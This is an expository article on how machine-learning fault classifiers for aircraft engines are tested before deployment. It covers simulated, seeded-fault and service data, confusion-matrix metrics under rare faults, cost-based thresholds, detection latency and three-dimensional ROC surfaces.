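# Validating machine-learning fault classifiers before they are fitted to aircraft engines

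## Engine fault classifiers and the data they learn from

An engine fault classifier is a trained model that takes measurements from an aircraft engine and assigns them to a class, either "healthy" or one of several named faults, such as a worn compressor or a stuck valve. Airlines, air forces and engine makers are interested in these models because engine maintenance has traditionally followed a fixed timetable, and reliable information about an engine's condition would let them do the work when the engine needs it. Both missed faults and false alarms can do harm, so engineers test a classifier before they fit it to an aircraft. How much they can conclude from those tests depends on what the engine's sensors can register and where the examples of faults came from.

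### The engine and its sensors

Most large airliners use turbofan engines. A fan at the front pushes most of the incoming air through a bypass duct around the engine's core and the rest into the core. There, compressors squeeze the air, a combustor burns fuel in it, and turbines draw energy from the hot gas to drive the fan and compressors. *A Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation of a Large Commercial Aircraft Engine* (DeCastro, Litt and Frederick, 2008) describes a representative layout with five rotating components on two shafts. The fan, low-pressure compressor and low-pressure turbine turn on the fan shaft, which has a design speed of 2,450 revolutions per minute. The high-pressure compressor and high-pressure turbine turn on the core shaft, which has a design speed of 9,300 revolutions per minute. To keep the airflow through the compressors stable, the engine has stator vanes whose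 angle the controller can change and a bleed valve that releases air from the core into the bypass duct.

Sensors along the gas path, the route of air and combustion gas through the engine, measure pressures, temperatures, the two shaft speeds and fuel flow. *Benchmarking Gas Path Diagnostic Methods* (Simon, Bird and colleagues, 2008) reports that there are usually four to eight of these sensors, depending on the engine. Most are there because the engine's control computer needs them, and fault diagnosis has to use the same readings. *Sensor Needs for Control and Health Management of Intelligent Aircraft Engines* (Simon, Garg and colleagues, 2004) reported that some stations in the gas path, such as the high-pressure turbine, had no sensor, partly because of the heat. A diagnostic method has to infer the condition of such a part from readings elsewhere. This is possible because the parts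 share the same air and shafts, so a fault in one changes the readings at others.

Damage to bearings, gears and shafts often has little effect on gas-path measurements, so engines carry other sensors to detect it. Accelerometers measure vibration. A defective bearing produces periodic impacts at a frequency that engineers can estimate from the bearing's geometry and the shaft speed. At the time of the 2004 review, though, engine monitoring systems mostly compared low-frequency vibration with a limit and lacked the onboard processing for high frequencies. In the oil system, a chip detector catches metal particles with a magnet, and a caught particle closes an electrical circuit that triggers a warning. Ground staff also periodically analyse oil samples for metal and contaminants.

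The amount of this data that reaches a classifier varies widely. An engine controller may sample its sensors 20 to 50 times a second, which at the lower rate gives 144,000 readings per sensor on a two-hour flight. Yet the typical ground system that Simon, Bird and colleagues describe receives two or three snapshots per flight. On an airliner, these might be taken at ground idle, at the highest exhaust gas temperature, and during cruise. Where possible, each is an average over a short period of steady operation. Snapshots take little storage and are easy to compare between flights, but they don't capture a fault that appears only while the engine accelerates.

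*An Integrated Architecture for Aircraft Engine Performance Monitoring and Fault Diagnostics* (Rinehart and Simon, 2015) uses a continuous stream of measurements over the whole run, which can shorten the delay before a diagnosis. But the stream includes every throttle change, when the readings of a healthy engine also change a great deal.

### Three kinds of fault

Simon, Bird and colleagues built a simulated fleet of engines with 18 possible faults of three kinds. The fleet was the forerunner of NASA's ProDiMES benchmark.

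| Kind of fault | What has gone wrong | Number in the simulated fleet | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | The fan, a compressor or a turbine no longer performs as it should | 5 | 1 to 7% |
| Actuator | The stator vanes or the bleed valve sit in the wrong position | 2 | 1 to 7% |
| Sensor | The engine is sound but one reading is off | 11 | 1 to 7 standard deviations of the sensor's noise, up or down |

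The simulation represents a component fault as a change in the component's efficiency and its flow capacity, which is how much gas it passes. Compressor faults lower both, while turbine faults move them in opposite directions. A sensor fault usually has a simpler signature, because only that sensor's reading changes. But if the controller uses that sensor to control the engine, a false reading changes how the engine runs, and the other readings change too.

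The measurable effects of an actuator fault can disappear and return within a single run. In Rinehart and Simon's test on a real engine, the test team deliberately failed a bleed valve in the open position. At low power the measurements almost exactly matched those of a healthy engine, because a healthy valve is also open at low power. A classifier given only ground-idle snapshots from this engine would have had no sign of the fault to detect.

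### Detection and isolation

Detection means establishing that a fault is present, and isolation means establishing which one. Simon, Bird and colleagues illustrate detection with an engine that develops a 3 percent fan fault on its hundredth flight. Their example method smooths each measurement over successive flights and compares the result with its value ten flights earlier. It raised the alarm on flight 104, when one of eight signals, the pressure at the outlet of the high-pressure compressor, downstream of the fan, crossed the threshold. The four-flight delay comes from the smoothing, which is meant to keep random outliers from raising false alarms.

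Isolation is harder. The same method had eight usable measurements to distinguish 18 faults, so it assumed that an engine has only one fault at a time and searched for the one that best explained the pattern.

The procedure that Rinehart and Simon used on streaming data makes both steps explicit. A model of the engine predicts each reading, and *r* is the list of differences between the measured and the predicted values. The detector computes a weighted sum of squares,

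WSSR = *r*ᵀ *R*⁻¹ *r*

where *R* is the covariance matrix of the sensor noise, so that a deviation in a noisy sensor counts for less. If the sum stays above a threshold for long enough, isolation begins. For each of eight candidate faults the procedure calculates the fault size that would best account for *r*, works out the deviations that a fault of that size would cause, and picks the candidate that leaves the smallest unexplained remainder. On the real engine this worked at steady power. During throttle transients it sometimes named the wrong fault.

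A machine-learning classifier replaces these formulas with a mapping learned from labelled examples. Engineers can still split the task into detecting a fault and identifying its type. *LiteInception* (2026), which studies light aircraft, uses one network to flag abnormal flights and a second to choose among 19 fault types for the flagged flights only. This follows the way maintenance crews work, but a fault that the first network misses never reaches the second.

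### What goes in, what comes out, and where the model runs

The input is usually a window, a short stretch of consecutive readings from several sensors that the model treats as one example. In *LiteInception* a window has 2,048 time steps and 15 sensor channels. Other models use summary statistics. Graves, Pankaj and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Prognostics and Diagnostics of Industrial Machinery*, extracted 361 features, such as means and ranges, from simulated flights and kept the 25 that ranked highest. They then trained a set of models to separate healthy engines from engines with one of seven types of fault. The best model, a small neural network that used only cruise data, classified 86.9 percent of cases correctly. The output is one label per case, so an engine with damage to both turbines is labeled as having a failing high-pressure turbine. A mechanic who followed the label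 would leave the other fault in place.

The model can run on the engine's own control computer, on a separate monitoring unit, or on the ground. Meggitt's *engine vibration monitoring* page describes a monitoring unit that collects data from several sensors, exchanges information with the engine controller and sends vibration readings to the cockpit. The unit is used on engines such as the GP7200 and the GEnx. A ground station has far more computing power but depends on the data the aircraft sends. The location also determines who or what acts on the diagnosis. Simon, Garg and colleagues describe a future engine in which a supervising computer adjusts the engine's control in response to the onboard diagnosis. A false alarm in that design could change how the engine runs, whereas a false alarm on the ground produces an inspection request that a person can question.

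In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) note that missing an imminent failure can lead to deaths, while an unnecessary grounding only costs money. That money matters more to a working airline than the contrast suggests. In *Pneuma*, a collection of airline flight records, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that too many false alarms can make inspection prohibitively expensive even when the system catches some real faults. An operator in that position is likely to start ignoring the alarms and so miss faults again.

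### Why labelled faults are scarce

To learn a fault, a classifier needs correctly labelled examples of it. Airlines have plenty of healthy data, but engines rarely fail, and preventive maintenance removes most parts before they can fail. Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) add in *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions for Prognostics and Diagnostics* that manufacturers and operators are reluctant to publish failure records because of possible legal action. Saxena (2010) notes in *Simulating Degradation Data for Prognostic Algorithm Development* that systems that ran to failure often had no monitoring instruments on board, while those with instruments were rarely allowed to fail.

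Developers respond by making faults in a simulator, by planting them in real machines, or by searching service records for the few that occurred.

### Simulated engines: C-MAPSS and N-CMAPSS

The name C-MAPSS (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation) refers both to a NASA simulator and to data sets that researchers have generated with it. The simulator models a two-shaft commercial turbofan with 90,000 pounds of thrust. Each rotating component has a performance map that relates shaft speed to flow, pressure ratio and efficiency, and 13 "health parameters" shift these maps. A constant shift represents wear, while one that changes over time represents a fault.

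Simulation is the only data source in which the true condition of every engine is known unambiguously. It also lets researchers introduce any fault, of any size, at any point in the flight envelope.

The best-known C-MAPSS data set, from 2008, contains readings from 21 sensor channels for 709 training engines run to failure, divided into four subsets. The simplest subset, FD001, has one operating condition and one kind of damage, to the high-pressure compressor. The hardest, FD004, has six operating conditions and also includes fan damage. The data include one snapshot per flight. The data set's designers intended it for predicting remaining useful life, the number of flights an engine has left, but researchers also train fault classifiers on it.

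*Predictive Maintenance* (2026) aims to predict the remaining life of combat aircraft engines using FD001 and FD004, data sets simulated with C-MAPSS, which models a commercial engine. DeCastro and colleagues consider the differences between commercial and military engines significant, including in their actuators, sensors and controllers. A good score on FD004 is therefore evidence of performance on a simulated airliner engine, but little evidence of performance on a fighter engine.

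N-CMAPSS, which Arias Chao and colleagues released in 2021, closes some of the distance to real flying. It covers 128 engines with seven failure modes that affect the flow, the efficiency or both in any of the five rotating components. The researchers fed the simulator with flight conditions recorded on board a commercial jet, so each flight is now a full series of readings through climb, cruise and descent. Each engine begins with slightly different wear. The moment a fault starts depends on how much energy the component has handled so far, which means that engines on long flights tend to develop faults after fewer flights. From then on the damage follows an exponential law. Cheng and Miao (2026), in *CruiseBench*, write it, without the noise term, as

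*D*(*t*) = exp(*a t*ᵇ) − 1

where *t* counts the flights since the fault began, *a* lies between 0.001 and 0.003, and *b* between 1.4 and 1.6. With values from the middle of those ranges, the damage after 40 flights is about ten times the damage after 10. A classifier that does well on this data may owe much of its score to late flights, where the fault is large and easy to recognise.

The omissions are just as specific:

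- The engines wear out within about a hundred flights, while real ones last for thousands.
- The data start above 10,000 feet, so takeoff is absent.
- Only faults that a change in flow or efficiency can express are included, and there are no accelerometers or oil sensors. A cracked shaft or a failing bearing has no place in it.
- The sensor noise is artificial, because the team had no real measurements from which to characterise it.

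A dataset can also have many rows but few engines. The data sheet for one part of the collection, Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset Under Real Flight Conditions*, lists 5.3 million training samples from six engines and 1.2 million test samples from three, taken once a second. Two of the three test engines fly shorter and lower routes than any engine in the training set, which makes the test more realistic but also means that its result depends on very few cases. Several studies use this part alone. Cheng and Miao found that studies also differ in how many samples they keep, from all of them to one in a thousand, and in which channels they feed to the model. They warn against treating the published scores as one ranking.

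Other simulators cover more machines and faults. Some model small laboratory engines such as the SR-30. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026), which describes real engine fault samples as "extremely scarce", uses a flight simulator to generate 19 types of fault, including cooling, lubrication and electrical faults that C-MAPSS leaves out. All these simulators share the limitation that the classifier learns the fault as their programmers imagined it.

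### Seeded faults

A seeded fault is one that engineers deliberately introduce into a real engine or test rig. The label is as certain as in a simulator, and the sensors, noise and engine response are real. The largest public seeded-fault effort for jet engines is NASA's Vehicle Integrated Propulsion Research programme (VIPR), a series of ground tests on a C-17 transport aircraft. The programme took substantial resources. NASA worked with the Federal Aviation Administration, the Air Force Research Laboratory, Boeing and three engine makers, and the Air Force supplied the aircraft and two F117 engines that were due for retirement. NASA's overview describes the programme as a way to introduce faults "that would otherwise be prohibitive". In the last test, in 2015, engineers fed volcanic ash into an engine.

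Most of the seeded faults had to be harmless because the engine had to survive to the next run. The gas-path faults that Rinehart and Simon analysed were two mispositioned bleed valves on one type of engine. Testers do not deliberately crack a turbine disk on a running engine to obtain training data, so seeded faults represent mild faults better than severe ones.

The VIPR data also showed directly how far a simulator was from a real engine. Rinehart and Simon had built their reference model from C-MAPSS40k, a related NASA simulator, and its predictions differed notably from the healthy F117. They had to adjust the model with test data before they could use it. The simulator did not include one of the two valves, so they derived that fault's signature from the test recordings. They also set their alarm thresholds by running fault-free VIPR data through the system and adjusting them until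 it raised no false alarms. The lack of false alarms on the fault-free runs is therefore partly a result of this tuning, and is weak evidence of how the system would perform on another engine.

Seeding faults is cheaper on smaller machines, and researchers can seed more kinds of fault. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) uses recordings from a car engine on a test bench. The leak in the engine's air path is physical, but the sensor faults are simulated by multiplying readings by a factor. A model trained only on these scaled readings may not recognise a real sensor that drifts, sticks or drops out. Each recording lasts about half an hour at 20 samples a second, or some 36,000 time steps, but the evaluation data include only one or two recordings per fault type.

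### Service records

Flight recordings from aircraft in service reflect real wear, weather, repairs and differences between individual engines, which simulators and test rigs lack. However, the recordings have no fault labels, so someone has to derive the labels by matching each recording with the maintenance log, which mechanics write for other purposes.

Maintenance records from other industries illustrate the problem. *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) applied a language model to 16,316 wind-turbine maintenance records and found that 3,441 (21 percent) did not contain enough information to name a failure mode. The framework does not treat the replacement of a part as proof that the part was faulty, and the same rule applies to aircraft. Mechanics sometimes swap a component on suspicion, and a label copied from the log will then teach the classifier that a healthy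 engine was faulty. *Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance* (2025) lists the errors in a real vehicle fleet's logs, including wrong vehicle identifiers, misspelt system names and wrong end dates. A wrong identifier attaches the fault to the wrong vehicle, and a wrong date attaches it to the wrong trips.

Even a perfect log gives the date of the repair but not when the fault began. Lin and colleagues adopt a convention of labelling the 100 flights before each documented fault as warning flights and leaving out the 400 before those. This rule is reasonable, but some of the 100 flights may have shown no symptoms, and a classifier that correctly calls them healthy will be scored as wrong. Service records also contain few severe faults because, as Saxena noted, someone usually intervenes before faults progress that far.

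### The order of the tests

Engineers test a model in stages, moving from cheap, artificial tests to expensive, realistic ones. During development they use k-fold cross-validation, in which they split the data into *k* parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until every part has served as the test. They then run the finished model once on a held-out test set. In a blind test, a stricter version, someone other than the developers keeps the true labels. Next they should test the model on data from a different source, such as recordings from a real engine if it learned from a simulator. They then load it onto the computer that will run it in service and connect that computer to a simulated engine. This hardware-in-the-loop test checks timing and memory use as well as the model's answers. Ground runs on a real engine follow, with seeded faults where the budget allows.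 The classifier then enters shadow operation, processing live data while nobody acts on its output, and people begin to rely on its alarms only after this stage. If the model fails at any stage, it goes back to development, and engineers need fresh test data after retraining it because the old test has influenced the design.

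## Confusion matrices and the error rates read from them

At each stage of testing, a confusion matrix counts how often each combination of true engine condition and classifier label occurs. The usual scores are calculated from these counts. Some of these scores change when faults become rarer, even if the classifier behaves the same way. A score from a test set with many faults can therefore be a poor guide to performance in airline service, where faults are rare.

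### Two classes

Suppose engineers test a classifier on 1,000 recordings of healthy engines and 1,000 of faulty ones. A faulty engine that it flags is a true positive (TP), and one that it passes as healthy is a false negative (FN), or missed fault. A healthy engine that it flags is a false positive (FP), or false alarm, and one that it passes is a true negative (TN). A classifier that flags 900 of the faulty engines and one of the healthy ones has this matrix:

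| True condition | Flagged as faulty | Passed as healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 900 (TP) | 100 (FN) | 1,000 |
| Healthy | 1 (FP) | 999 (TN) | 1,000 |
| Total | 901 | 1,099 | 2,000 |

The first row gives the detection rate, the share of faulty cases that the classifier flags, which is 90 percent. This is also called the true positive rate, sensitivity or recall. The second row gives the false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, the share of healthy cases that the classifier flags, which is 0.1 percent. The first column gives the precision, the share of alarms that are real, which is 900 out of 901, or 99.9 percent.

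Four other scores each summarize the matrix in one number. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier labels correctly. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares labeled correctly in each class, which are 90 and 99.9 percent here. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it is low if either is low. Cohen's kappa compares the accuracy with the accuracy that random labels would reach if they came in the same proportions as the classifier's. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

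*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) puts the true class in the rows, as above, while *A Three-Dimensional Receiver Operator Characteristic Surface Diagnostic Metric* (Simon, 2010) puts it in the columns. Mixing up the two layouts in the example gives a detection rate of 99.9 percent (900 of 901) and a false-alarm rate of 9.1 percent (100 of 1,099). Some papers print row percentages instead of counts. These show the detection rate of each class directly, but 100 percent could mean 5 cases or 5,000, and readers cannot calculate the precision without the class sizes.

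### When faults are rare

If an airline runs the same classifier on 100,000 flights, 10 of which have a faulty engine, the classifier catches about 9 of the 10. It also flags 0.1 percent of the 99,990 healthy flights, which is about 100 false alarms, so about 9 of its roughly 109 alarms are real.

| Measure | Formula | 1,000 healthy, 1,000 faulty | 99,990 healthy, 10 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 90% |
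| False-alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | (detection rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2 | 94.95% | 94.95% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / *T* | 94.95% | 99.90% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 99.9% | 8.3% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.947 | 0.151 |
| Kappa | (accuracy − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) | 0.899 | 0.151 |

Here *T* is the total number of cases, and the chance accuracy is

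*p*ₑ = [(TP + FN)(TP + FP) + (FP + TN)(FN + TN)] / *T*²

Accuracy, precision, F1 and kappa depend on prevalence, the share of cases that are faulty, whereas detection rate, false-alarm rate and balanced accuracy do not. Accuracy is the most misleading of the first four here, because it rises to 99.90 percent even though most alarms are false. A classifier that always answered "healthy" would score 99.99 percent and never find a fault.

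Precision follows from the two error rates and the prevalence π:

precision = π*D* / (π*D* + (1 − π)*F*)

where *D* is the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. With the rates in the example, half the alarms are real when about one flight in 900 has a fault. If only one flight in 10,000 has a fault, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009 percent for half the alarms to be real.

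A test with 1,000 healthy cases cannot establish a rate that low. It cannot even establish a rate of 0.1 percent with much confidence, since that would rest on a single false alarm. Baygin and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for proportions. For one false alarm in 1,000 cases, it runs from about 0.02 to 0.56 percent. Over 99,990 healthy flights, this means 18 to 564 false alarms and a precision between roughly 33 and 2 percent.

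F1 does not include true negatives, the healthy cases that a classifier correctly passes. In an example constructed by Baygin and colleagues, F1 stayed at 0.900 while the number of true negatives rose from 0 to 10,000. F1 also depends on which class is called positive. On another of their matrices, it was 0.727 with the rare class as positive and 0.984 with the common one. Kappa can differ widely between tests with the same accuracy. Two of their matrices both had 85 percent agreement, but kappa was 0.70 where the classes were about equal in size and 0.32 where one class dominated. Reporting the counts lets readers calculate any of these scores and adjust for a different prevalence.

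### Several faults

With several fault types the matrix has one row and one column for each. Davison and Drummond, in *Application of Cost Matrices and Cost Curves*, invented an example for a gas turbine with 440 faults of four types. They printed proportions, with the true fault in the columns. Converted to counts, with the true fault in the rows, it looks like this:

| True fault | Labelled bleed valve | Labelled compressor | Labelled low-pressure turbine | Labelled high-pressure turbine | Total |
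|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed valve | 210 | 18 | 0 | 10 | 238 |
| Compressor | 11 | 38 | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| Low-pressure turbine | 0 | 0 | 92 | 4 | 96 |
| High-pressure turbine | 3 | 3 | 12 | 38 | 56 |
| Total | 224 | 59 | 105 | 52 | 440 |

The diagonal holds the correct labels, 378 in all, so the accuracy is 86 percent. The other cells show which faults the classifier confuses. For example, it labels 12 of the 56 high-pressure turbine faults as low-pressure turbine faults. This matrix has no healthy class. A full matrix would have a healthy row, with the false alarms in the fault columns, and a healthy column for the missed faults.

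The mix of faults affects these scores much as prevalence does. Engineers who seed faults usually seed equal numbers of each type, while in service some types are far more common. To correct for this, Davison and Drummond divide each cell by the total for its true class, which removes the effect of the test's mix, and then multiply by the share of that fault expected in service. In their example, accuracy is 82 percent with equal numbers of each fault and 86 percent with the service mix. The effect on single labels can be larger. Of the engines labelled "compressor", 86 percent have a compressor fault in the equal mix but only 64 percent do in the service mix, because bleed valve faults are much more common in service and some of them are mislabelled "compressor".

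Small tests can also leave cells empty by chance. Davison and Drummond simulated a seeded-fault test by drawing 10 cases of each type from their 440. The classifier labelled all 10 compressor faults in the sample correctly, although in the full data it labelled 11 of 50 as bleed valve faults. To address this, they add a small constant to every cell before calculating confidence intervals, so that empty cells also have an interval.

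Balanced accuracy is the mean of the classes' detection rates, so each class has equal weight however rare it is. Macro F1 is the plain mean of the classes' F1 scores, and weighted F1 weights them by class size. Baygin and colleagues constructed a matrix with classes of 800, 150 and 50 cases. Accuracy was 0.890 and weighted F1 0.888, but macro F1 was 0.707 because F1 for the smallest class was only 0.444. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) compares these averages and finds no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy, since prevalence strongly affects both. In fault diagnosis the smallest class may be the most dangerous fault, so the results for each class matter more than any average.

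An ordinary multi-class matrix has no cell for an engine with two faults at once. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025), a study of bearings, replaces the single choice among classes with a separate yes-or-no question for each fault. Each question then has its own two-class matrix, and an engine can have two labels. Engineers can also set a separate alarm threshold for each fault.

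### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Most classifiers calculate a score, and engineers choose the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. Noise and differences between engines make the scores of healthy and faulty engines overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. A lower threshold catches more faults but also causes more false alarms.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Both rates are zero when the threshold is too high for the classifier to flag any case, and 100 percent when it is low enough to flag every case. The area under the curve is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

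Prevalence does not affect the curve, because both axes are rates within one true class, but fault size does. Simon points out that larger faults are easier to detect and give a larger area under the curve, so a good result on large faults may not hold for the early, small ones that maintenance crews most want to find.

The area under the curve also gives little weight to the part that matters for engines. An airline that can accept one false alarm in 1,000 flights needs a threshold with a false-alarm rate in the leftmost thousandth of the horizontal axis. That strip contributes at most 0.001 to the area, so two classifiers with an area of 0.98 may have very different detection rates there. Simon recommends also comparing classifiers at a false-alarm rate that suits the application.

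Some researchers prefer to plot precision against detection rate when faults are rare. Baygin and colleagues duplicated the healthy cases in a test set until prevalence fell from 50 to 1 percent. The area under the ROC curve stayed at 0.866, while average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, fell from 0.884 to 0.354. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that the ROC area correctly measures how well the scores separate the two groups even when events are rare, contrary to the common conclusion that it is misleading. They add that no particular ROC area makes a model useful, because usefulness depends on the consequences of errors.

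### The cost of each error

The best threshold for raising an alarm depends on how much worse a missed fault is than a false alarm. Van Calster and colleagues give an example from surgery, where doctors often operate more extensively if the probability of cancer is above 10 percent. That threshold is consistent with accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. If a missed fault is *m* times as bad as a false alarm, the classifier should raise an alarm when the probability of a fault is above 1/(1 + *m*), which is 1 percent for *m* = 99.

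The rule works only if the probabilities are right for the fleet. A classifier trained on equal numbers of healthy and faulty engines will usually give probabilities that are far too high for a fleet where one flight in 10,000 has a fault. Engineers can correct the probabilities or choose the threshold that minimises cost on separate validation data. Baygin and colleagues tried the second method with a miss 20 times as costly as a false alarm and 10 percent of cases positive. On new test data, the threshold with the best validation F1 cost 473.5 units per 1,000 cases, more than any other rule they tried. The usual threshold of 0.5 cost 414, and the threshold with the lowest validation cost cost 279.5. Tuning a fault classifier for F1 may therefore lead to an expensive threshold.

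Whether the classifier in the rare-fault example is worth using also depends on costs. Compared with having no classifier, it catches 9 more faults but raises 100 false alarms, so it is worth using if catching a fault saves more than about 11 times the cost of a false alarm. A precision of 8 percent may therefore be acceptable, provided that mechanics keep responding when about eleven of every twelve alarms are false.

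Davison and Drummond handle unequal costs with a cost matrix, which has the same layout as the confusion matrix and holds the cost of each outcome. Passing a healthy engine costs nothing. A false alarm costs an investigation, and a correctly identified fault costs an investigation and a repair. A missed fault potentially costs the most, because of unscheduled downtime and secondary damage to the engine. Detecting a fault but naming the wrong one adds the cost of further investigation. Multiplying the two matrices cell by cell and summing the results gives the mean cost per diagnosis.

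Vieira and colleagues criticise multi-class accuracy for treating a wrong fault label and a missed fault as equal errors. In their invented figures, a high-pressure turbine fault costs 30 units with the correct label and 39 with the label "low-pressure turbine". The mislabelled engine still goes to a mechanic, who will look at the turbines, while a missed fault gets no inspection. But a wrong label can be as bad as a miss if it sends the mechanic to the wrong place. If the classifier labels a compressor fault as a sensor fault, a mechanic may replace the sensor and return the engine to service with the compressor still damaged.

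Davison and Drummond also use cost curves, which show whether a classifier is worth having over a range of costs and prevalences. Each point on the ROC curve becomes a straight line. The horizontal axis combines prevalence and cost into one quantity,

*x* = π*C*ₘ / (π*C*ₘ + (1 − π)*C*ₐ)

where *C*ₘ is the cost of a miss and *C*ₐ that of a false alarm. The vertical axis is the normalised expected cost, (1 − *D*)*x* + *F*(1 − *x*). Always answering "healthy" has the cost *x*. At one faulty flight in 10,000, with a miss 100 times as costly as a false alarm, the example classifier has a cost of 0.002 and the always-healthy program 0.010. If the two errors cost the same, the classifier is about ten times as expensive as doing nothing.

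### What counts as one case

The meaning of a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate depends on what it is a percentage of. If the classifier gives one label per flight, the rate is one false alarm in 1,000 flights. If it labels 20 readings a second on a two-hour flight, the rate is 144 false alarms per flight. To keep to one false alarm in 1,000 flights at 20 readings a second, the rate per reading would have to be about 0.0000007 percent, assuming errors are independent.

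In other monitoring systems, too, frequent testing can produce many false alarms even when each test has a low false-alarm rate. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers 100,000 sensor channels tested once a second, or 8.64 billion tests a day. Limiting chance alerts to one every ten days would require a threshold 6.8 standard deviations from normal, which could hide slowly developing faults. The paper recommends combining evidence over time and across sensors instead.

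Counting each fault event once is closest to what an operator cares about, but it leaves few cases. In *Fault Detection under Uncertainty* (2026), a detector for wind turbines had a false-alarm rate of about 0.08 percent and missed three of nine injected faults. One miss more or fewer would have changed the miss rate by 11 percentage points.

Cutting recordings into windows gives engineers many more cases, but windows from one engine resemble each other and are not independent evidence. Baygin and colleagues illustrate the problem with 700 invented segments from 10 participants, who correspond to engines in the case of a fault classifier. Accuracy over all segments was 86 percent, yet most segments were correct for only 7 of the 10 participants, because three participants with many segments dominated the total. The 95 percent interval was 83 to 88 percent when segments were treated as independent,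 but 68 to 92 percent when whole participants were resampled.

### Detection latency and persistence rules

Detection latency is the time, or the number of flights, between the start of a fault and the first correct alarm. Its effect on the detection rate depends on how testers count cases. *Aircraft Engine Gas Path Diagnostic Methods* (Simon, Borguet and colleagues, 2013) uses the NASA benchmark ProDiMES, in which each of the first 10 flights with an abrupt fault is a separate case. A method that first flags the fault on the fifth flight and keeps flagging it has a detection rate of 60 percent, although it found the fault. This is partly why detection rates on ProDiMES look low. If testers count fault events instead, the same method scores 100 percent, so they have to report latency separately. Latency averaged over detected faults leaves out the faults that the method missed.

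A persistence rule reduces false alarms by requiring several flags in a row before the system raises an alarm, but it also delays the detection of real faults. In the rare-fault example, if false flags were independent, two in a row would occur about once in a million flights, so the 100,000 flights would produce about 0.1 false alarms instead of 100. If the classifier flagged a real fault on 90 percent of flights, again independently, the system would raise the alarm by the second flight with a probability of 81 percent and by the fourth with a probability of 97 percent.

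Real errors are rarely independent. A sensor that reads slightly high today will probably read high tomorrow, and a heavily worn but sound engine looks unusual on every flight. Suppose that after one false flag there is a 50 percent chance of another on the next flight. The 100 false flags then form about 50 runs, half of which last at least two flights. Requiring two flags in a row therefore leaves about 25 false alarms instead of 0.1, and requiring three still leaves about 12. Within a flight the correlation can be even stronger, since overlapping windows contain many of the same readings. Smoothing has a similar effect, because each smoothed value includes part of the previous one.

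Missed faults can be correlated too. A detection rate of 90 percent per flight could mean that the classifier flags every fault on nine flights out of ten, or that it flags nine out of ten faults on every flight and never flags the tenth. A persistence rule works well in the first case, but in the second, waiting longer will not reveal the tenth fault. Engineers can tell the two cases apart only from the sequence of labels for each engine, which a confusion matrix does not contain.

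*Simultaneous Sequential Detection of Multiple Interacting Faults* (2010) formalizes the trade-off between false alarms and delay by limiting the probability of a false alarm and choosing, among the rules that meet the limit, the one with the shortest average delay. When errors are correlated, engineers need continuous recordings from many healthy engines to check whether a rule meets the limit, because multiplying the rates for single flights gives far too low an estimate of the probability of a false alarm.

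### Simon's three-dimensional ROC surface

An ROC curve does not show how quickly a method detects a fault or whether it identifies the right one. Simon adds both measures. He first draws a second curve under the usual one, whose vertical axis is the correct classification rate, the share of faulty cases that the method both detects and labels correctly. The second curve can never lie above the first because a fault must trigger an alarm before it gets a label. It may also never reach 100 percent, since a threshold low enough to flag every fault does not guarantee the right labels.

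Latency forms the third axis and turns the two curves into surfaces. The calculation has five steps:

1. Collect healthy and faulty data in which the sizes of the faults match those expected in service.
2. Choose a grid of false-alarm rates and latencies, up to the longest acceptable delay.
3. Use the healthy data to find the threshold that gives each false-alarm rate at each latency.
4. Apply these thresholds to the faulty data and record the detection rate and correct classification rate at each grid point.
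5. Calculate the volume under each surface, scaled so that a perfect method scores 1.

The difference between the two volumes, divided by the detection volume, measures how often the method names the wrong fault after detecting one.

Simon tried this on simulated C-MAPSS engines with four sensors and three possible faults, in the fan, the high-pressure compressor or the low-pressure turbine. The test data covered 5,000 healthy engines and 600 faulty ones, with 20 snapshots each. He combined three levels of smoothing with two classifiers, a weighted least-squares method that uses a linear model of each fault's effects and a small neural network trained on simulated faults. Moderate smoothing gave the best overall results:

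| Fault | Detection volume | Correct-label volume, least squares | Correct-label volume, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | 0.820 | 0.652 | 0.760 |
| High-pressure compressor | 0.943 | 0.901 | 0.892 |
| Low-pressure turbine | 0.955 | 0.851 | 0.914 |
| All | 0.906 | 0.801 | 0.855 |

The neural network was better overall but slightly worse on compressor faults. The best amount of smoothing depended on latency, the number of snapshots taken with the fault present. After one snapshot, the methods without smoothing were best, because smoothing dilutes the first faulty reading with earlier healthy ones. After 11 snapshots, heavy smoothing was best. Choosing from an ordinary ROC curve at either latency would have missed the method that does best over the whole range.

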